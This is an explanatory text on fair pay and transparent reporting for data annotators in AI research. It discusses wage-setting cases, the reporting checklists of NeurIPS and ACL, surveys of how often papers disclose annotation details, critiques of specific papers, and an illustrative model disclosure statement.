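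The worry about undue inducement is most justified when a client adds a bonus for harmful work to a very low wage. Perrigo reported that Sama's most junior workers on the OpenAI project had a basic salary of about $170 a month and received about $70 more because the material was explicit. An extra 41% is hard to refuse on that salary. If a review board banned the bonus, the workers would do the same work for less. It would be better to raise the basic wage so that people can afford to refuse the work.

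### When fair pay makes a bid look expensive

Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, tried to pay annotators as experts. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues followed its work from April to December 2024 and interviewed 12 contributors and staff. In one project, 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote Hindi prompts to test whether AI models respond safely to hate and sexual violence. The client was MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that builds AI benchmarks.

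Tattle paid everyone 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. It chose a flat rate even though some contributors had secure jobs and others lived on short contracts. One assistant professor compared the money to a gift. A technology policy consultant who had worked with Tattle before turned the project down because the pay was too low. Fewer people took part than the budget allowed, so Tattle shared out the remaining money, which raised the rate to about 1,820 rupees an hour.

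If the usual Indian rate is a tenth of Tattle's, it is about 120 rupees an hour. Again assuming an eight-hour day, GENDIS paid its Indian annotators 50 rupees an hour, which is less than half the usual rate and below the minimum wage.

MLCommons accepted Tattle's proposal only as a pilot. Tattle concluded that funders would consider its approach too expensive for larger datasets. The founder of another data company told the researchers that new firms quote very low prices to win contracts, and that firms that pay fair wages lose them. The study focuses on one unusual organisation, and its lead author helped develop Tattle's pay principles, so it cannot show how often funders reject fair bids.

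A funder might accept these costs for a pilot but hesitate over anything bigger. Even if all 23 people had attended all six 90-minute workshops, the basic payments would have come to about $2,800, or $1.40 for each of the 2,000 prompts. The usual Indian rate would have saved about $2,500. For 200,000 prompts, the same method would cost $280,000, compared with $28,000 at the usual rate. Part of that cost is for discussion, because Tattle paid people to talk through cases together as well as to write.

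A funder can stop bidders from competing on low wages by setting a pay floor in its call for proposals, so that they have to compete on management, tools and quality instead. If it leaves wages to the bidders and picks the cheapest bid, it is in effect choosing low pay, even if its own policy promises fair treatment.

### Choosing a rate on a fixed budget

Suppose the university has $3,000 for the 200 hours of corrections. That covers a local living wage in each country, but the Americans would then earn almost 13 times as much as the Kenyans for the same work. The team can narrow the gap by correcting less audio:

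| Rule | Audio corrected | Each American earns | Each Kenyan earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local living wage | 50 hours | $500 | $39 |
| Equal purchasing power | 43 hours | $433 | $167 |
| One rate of $25.02 | 30 hours | $300 | $300 |

If the recogniser can learn enough from 30 hours of audio, the single rate is the best choice. The ten verifiers share a style guide and may well compare their pay, and the team would struggle to explain why one second checker earns $25 an hour and the other $2. If the recogniser needs more audio, rates with equal purchasing power are a reasonable compromise. On a project with thousands of annotators, the single rate could cost millions, so a local living wage is the realistic minimum, with higher pay for tested skills.

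The team should ask for more money before accepting either compromise. Paying everyone $25.02 for all 50 hours would cost another $2,004, a small part of most research grants.

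## Reporting the work, and judging a published report

People outside a project can't judge its pay or the quality of its labels unless the team publishes how it did the work. For example, "native speakers corrected the transcripts" could describe well-paid linguists or rushed, unpaid students.

### What to report

| Item | What to state | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Who decided, what they decided and why. If nobody asked, say so | Tell an independent decision from the team's own opinion |
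| Recruitment | The platform, vendor or personal contact, and how people qualified | Judge who is missing, and who might have found it hard to refuse |
| Location | The country each group worked in | Compare pay with local wages |
| Hours | The total and the range per person, including training and waiting | Check the wage, and estimate the cost of repeating the work |
| Effective wage | The average and the lowest, after fees | See whether slow workers earned much less than the average |
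| Training | Its length, and any feedback or pass mark | Repeat the work, and judge whether people understood the rules |
| Language | Which languages people know, and how the team tested them | Judge whether they could understand the material |
| Relevant background | Only the traits or qualifications that could affect the labels | See whose judgment the labels represent |
| Agreement | The measure, its value and how the team settled disagreements | Estimate how noisy the labels are |
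| Rejected work | How much the team left out, why, and whether it paid | Spot unpaid work, or a filter that removed honest disagreement |

The team should record hours and rejected work as it goes along, because both are hard to reconstruct a year later.

Conference checklists cover only some of this. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has two questions about human work. Authors must state whether they include the full instructions and details of any pay, and whether they describe the risks to participants and any ethics approval. The checklist's guidance sets a pay floor at the minimum wage in the data collector's country, but "data collector" could mean the researcher or the worker.

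The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022. The checklist asks authors about instructions, recruitment, consent, ethics review and the annotators' basic demographics and location. Authors must also discuss whether the pay was adequate for where the annotators live. The questions about annotators do not cover hours, training, agreement or rejected work.

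Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) designed *CrowdWorkSheets* to document the decisions behind a dataset. A team using it explains which parts of the task are subjective, whose perspectives it wanted, and why it chose its platform and pay standard. The team also explains how individual answers became the released labels and whether annotators can later withdraw their data. Answering these questions takes longer than completing a conference checklist, but it suits projects that collect opinions, where the choice of annotators partly determines the result.

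### How often researchers report these details

Shmueli and colleagues surveyed 703 crowdsourcing papers from 2015 to 2020. Researchers discussed payment in only 122 of them, sometimes giving just the total cost, and mentioned ethics review or an exemption in only 14.

Psychologists who hire the same kind of workers report much more than AI researchers do. Hawkins and Mittelstadt looked at 268 psychology papers from 2021 that mentioned Mechanical Turk. Of these, 72% disclosed an ethics review and 90% gave demographics, compared with 10% and 9% of crowdsourcing papers at NeurIPS from 2018 to 2021. The gap exists partly because psychologists usually study the workers themselves. But even among NeurIPS papers that studied workers' behaviour, only 10 of 22 disclosed a review.

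Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, made the largest count so far. They searched papers from ACL's conferences and journal for terms such as "human evaluation", then used a language model to extract up to 26 details about each annotation task. They found 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The table gives the share of tasks with each detail, and some totals are calculated from their counts.

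| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Whether they were paid or unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| A pay figure | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Instructions complete enough to reuse | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | 24.0% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
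| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |

Some of the higher figures overstate how much researchers report. A team counts as reporting recruitment even if it writes only that the annotators were students. Kunilovskaya and colleagues put reporting of expertise at 86.5%, but that includes 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. Researchers described their annotators' expertise for about 47% of tasks. A pay figure can be an hourly rate, a price per item or a total, so readers could work out an hourly wage for fewer than 28% of tasks.

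The low figures for age and gender are less worrying because those traits matter for far fewer tasks than language and training do. Neither matters when people tag parts of speech, for example.

Researchers named a measure of agreement for only about 40% of tasks, although such measures don't apply when only one person handles each item. A table in the paper gives the share of tasks with an agreement value as more than 99%. The two figures can't both be right, and the higher one looks like a counting error.

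The model's readings are accurate enough to show broad patterns. On 64 tasks that people had also coded, it matched their final answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. The search terms favoured papers that emphasise human annotation, so the true rates across all papers may be lower.

Researchers also left out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often for human evaluations of models than for dataset creation, even though such evaluations often support a paper's main claim. One possible reason is that the researchers did some of the rating themselves and did not think of it as annotation.

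### Did the checklists improve reporting?

To test the effect of ACL's checklist, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score: the share of applicable details that the researchers had reported. They then ran an interrupted time-series test, which fits one line to the scores before a change and another to those after it:

score = a + b × t + c × after + d × (t × after)

Here t is the number of years since 2022 (negative for earlier years), and "after" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. The value of c is the immediate jump in 2022, and d is the change in the yearly trend.

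Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, stepped up modestly in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist immediately improved scores by a substantial amount. The slowdown does not show that the checklist did harm, because scores cannot exceed 100% and a steep rise has to level off eventually.

The test has several weaknesses. It has only four years of earlier data and no comparison group of conferences without a checklist. ACL's conferences adopted the checklist at different times, while changing how they organised peer review. Some authors may have improved their reporting earlier, after NeurIPS introduced its own checklist in 2021.

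The score also includes many details that ACL does not ask for, such as training and the number of annotators. If a task had 12 applicable details and the checklist raised reporting of three of them by 20 percentage points each, the average score would rise by only five points, which is easy to miss. Consent and ethics review were not among the 26 details, so the study cannot show whether the checklist affected them.

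Hawkins and Mittelstadt found a much larger change at NeurIPS. Researchers disclosed payment in 4% of crowdsourcing papers in 2018, 11% in 2019, 12% in 2020 and 54% in 2021, the first year of the checklist. The share mentioning ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%.

These percentages come from only 34 papers in 2020 and 48 in 2021, but payment disclosure probably still rose by at least 25 percentage points. The figures for ethics review are compatible with anything from a 16-point fall to an 18-point rise, so they rule out a rise as large as the one in payment disclosure, but little else.

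The wording of the questions may explain the difference. In 2021 NeurIPS asked for the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on participants, which anyone who has paid workers can answer. It asked for links to IRB approvals only "if applicable", so authors who believed they needed no approval could skip the question.

The NeurIPS and ACL findings are compatible. Hawkins and Mittelstadt tracked a single detail that NeurIPS had explicitly requested, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested an average of many details. In the ACL data, mentions of pay rose by 26 points between the two periods, more than any other detail. But reporting of the number of annotators rose by 19 points although ACL didn't ask for it, so much of the improvement may have come from a general trend. Running the time-series test on pay alone would help separate the effect of ACL's request from that trend.

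Authors probably answer specific questions and skip vague ones. If so, NeurIPS weakened its checklist when it stopped asking for an hourly wage and started asking for details about compensation. A better checklist would ask for the lowest effective wage as a number and the name of the body that decided whether the project needed ethics review.

### MedFabric: a clear hourly rate, but no hours

Kwok and colleagues recruited three people by cold email to look for altered facts in medical answers. They paid $50 an hour, and explained the study and obtained consent on a call. They report that all three annotators lived in the United States and that none was an author, and they reproduce the questions the annotators saw. These are almost exactly the topics in ACL's checklist, which may be why the paper doesn't report the hours worked. An annotator who spent three minutes on each of the 120 pairs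 of answers would have earned $300, but readers cannot tell how long the work took or whether the rate covered the call.

The team states that it sought no ethics review because it kept no personal data, used only published abstracts and exposed nobody to risk. It does not say whether anyone outside the project agreed.

An outside opinion would have been useful, even though an IRB would probably have exempted such a low-risk study. The team used the annotators' responses to confirm that the altered answers were wrong, which is a finding about the answers. But it also published each annotator's score to show how well experts detect such errors, which is arguably a finding about the annotators.

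The annotators' qualifications are also unclear. The abstract refers to "expert clinicians", but the appendix mentions only biomedical training, and the team suggests using licensed clinicians as a future improvement. A practising doctor and a biology graduate could both fit the appendix's description, and readers need to know which took part to judge whether doctors can spot these errors.

### AVSCap: much about the videos, little about the annotators

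*AVSCap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 1,226 videos with detailed English captions. Annotators described everything they saw and heard in short segments, and a second group checked the combined captions. The ethics section covers the public sources of the videos and a licence that limits their use to academic research. The main text does not give the number of annotators, their location, their pay or their level of English.

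The annotators probably did a lot of work. The videos last about 20 hours in total, so if each minute took half an hour to caption, the first group alone worked for about 600 hours. The team discarded videos that lacked speech, music or sound effects. The paper describes this step after the captioning, so annotators may have captioned videos that were later discarded, and readers cannot tell whether they were paid for that work.

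A report that calls a project like this exempt from ethics review would also need to name who decided, because institutions and countries have different rules on who may grant an exemption. The annotators may have been salaried staff or well-paid students, but readers can't tell from the main text.

### GENDIS: full pay rates, but no reason for skipping review

Koch and colleagues published their pay rates for each country along with the approximate hours, though not the length of a paid day.

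They also state that the study had no formal institutional review but, unlike Kwok and colleagues, they give no reason. They had a stronger case for seeking review, because their annotators read sexist and violent comments and could give information about their own backgrounds. The team warned the annotators about the content, let them take breaks and offered a contact for distressing cases. The paper does not report whether anyone used that contact.

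The nine annotators were recruited through professional networks. The team acknowledges that they may therefore share similar views. Some may also have found it awkward to refuse a colleague.

Koch and colleagues report agreement for each country, which is more useful than a single average. Agreement on whether a comment refers to gender was 0.80 in India, 0.79 in Kenya and 0.54 in Nigeria, so the Nigerian labels call for more caution. They attribute much of the disagreement over tone to ambiguous phrases such as "big boy", and note that the annotators did not know every language in the sample. Each country had three annotators, so nobody can tell how much each problem contributed.

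### A model statement for the 50 hours

Suppose the team finds enough money to pay everyone $25.02 an hour for all 50 hours of audio. With invented results, its statement could read:

> Thirteen people checked 50 hours of advice-line calls in a Somali dialect: ten verifiers, two second checkers and an adjudicator. The IRB at [university] decided that they were not human subjects, because we study the recordings, not the people who correct them. It separately approved our use of the callers' recordings, and [committee] approved the work in Kenya. We recruited through community groups. Twenty-four people took a paid one-hour test of 40 clips, 15 passed and 13 accepted the job. All 13 speak the dialect at home. Five verifiers lived in the United States and five in Nairobi. We did not ask about age, gender or education, because we had no reason to expect them to affect the corrections. After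 the test, we paid everyone $25.02 an hour, a total of $7,156 for 286 hours, and covered all transfer fees. The hours include two hours of training per person and five hours of software problems that people reported in a final survey. Each verifier spent between 17 and 27 hours correcting transcripts. The second checkers each transcribed the same two hours of calls without seeing a draft. Their versions differed in 7% of words, and the adjudicator settled the differences. Compared with the adjudicated transcript, 11% of words were wrong in the machine drafts and 2.4% after correction. Verifiers skipped 96 clips and marked 310 as unintelligible. We left these clips out of the training data but paid for the time, and we withheld no pay. One person complained that the style guide omitted a common spelling, and we changed it. Everyone could see a counsellor during paid time. Because the group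 is small, we do not publish individual error rates or the number who used counselling.

The statement fits on a page, and a reader can check the wage by dividing the total pay by the hours. If a vendor had employed the verifiers, the team would also have to explain how it knows what they received. The team should show the draft to the verifiers before publication, because they are the most likely to notice missing hours.

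### Privacy in small teams

Thorough reporting can make annotators identifiable. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite Haber and colleagues' 2023 dataset of online attacks as an example of comprehensive reporting. Haber and colleagues hired 14 annotators through Upwork and listed their ethnicities, including one person who identified as Minang, one as Javanese and one as from Flores. They let annotators decline to answer, and listed ethnicity separately from age and gender. But someone who knew a Minang annotator on Upwork might guess that this person had worked on the project.

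Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that demands for better reporting should not pressure researchers into collecting sensitive details they do not need. If a trait matters to the result but publishing it would identify someone, researchers can give the details to the ethics board in confidence.

### Claims that readers cannot check

Protecting annotators' privacy can also make a paper's statements about them impossible to verify. Kwok and colleagues discarded identifying details as soon as they had confirmed each person's biomedical background, so nobody can now find out whether the annotators were clinicians. A university office outside the project could confirm qualifications and payments before the team deletes the records, and the paper could name that office.

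Readers can at least check whether the reported numbers are consistent. If a team reports that an annotator labelled 3,000 long conversations in ten hours, the annotator had 12 seconds for each, so either the hours are wrong or the annotator didn't read the conversations properly.

The average published wage probably overstates what annotators typically earn, because teams that pay well have more reason to disclose their rates. But an unreported wage is not necessarily low, since some teams never thought to mention it.

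### What companies keep secret

A conference can demand answers only from people who submit papers. Hawkins and Mittelstadt could not easily conclude that companies disclose less than universities in their published work. The larger disclosure gap is in data that companies use to train commercial products and never describe in a paper.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Detailed instructions can show competitors what a company wants its next model to do, and a list of vendors and prices can help rivals recruit the same people. These reasons are much weaker for the lowest effective wage, the countries where annotators work, and whether anyone independent reviewed distressing tasks. A company could publish all three without revealing how it trains its models.

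Some companies may not know what their annotators earn, because they pay a vendor a flat fee and never ask. Confidentiality agreements can also prevent annotators from correcting a misleading account. Outsiders depend on journalists, lawsuits and surveys, which tend to uncover the worst cases and reveal little about ordinary ones. Large customers could get better information by requiring records of wages and ethics review before they buy a model, as a careful client does with a data vendor.
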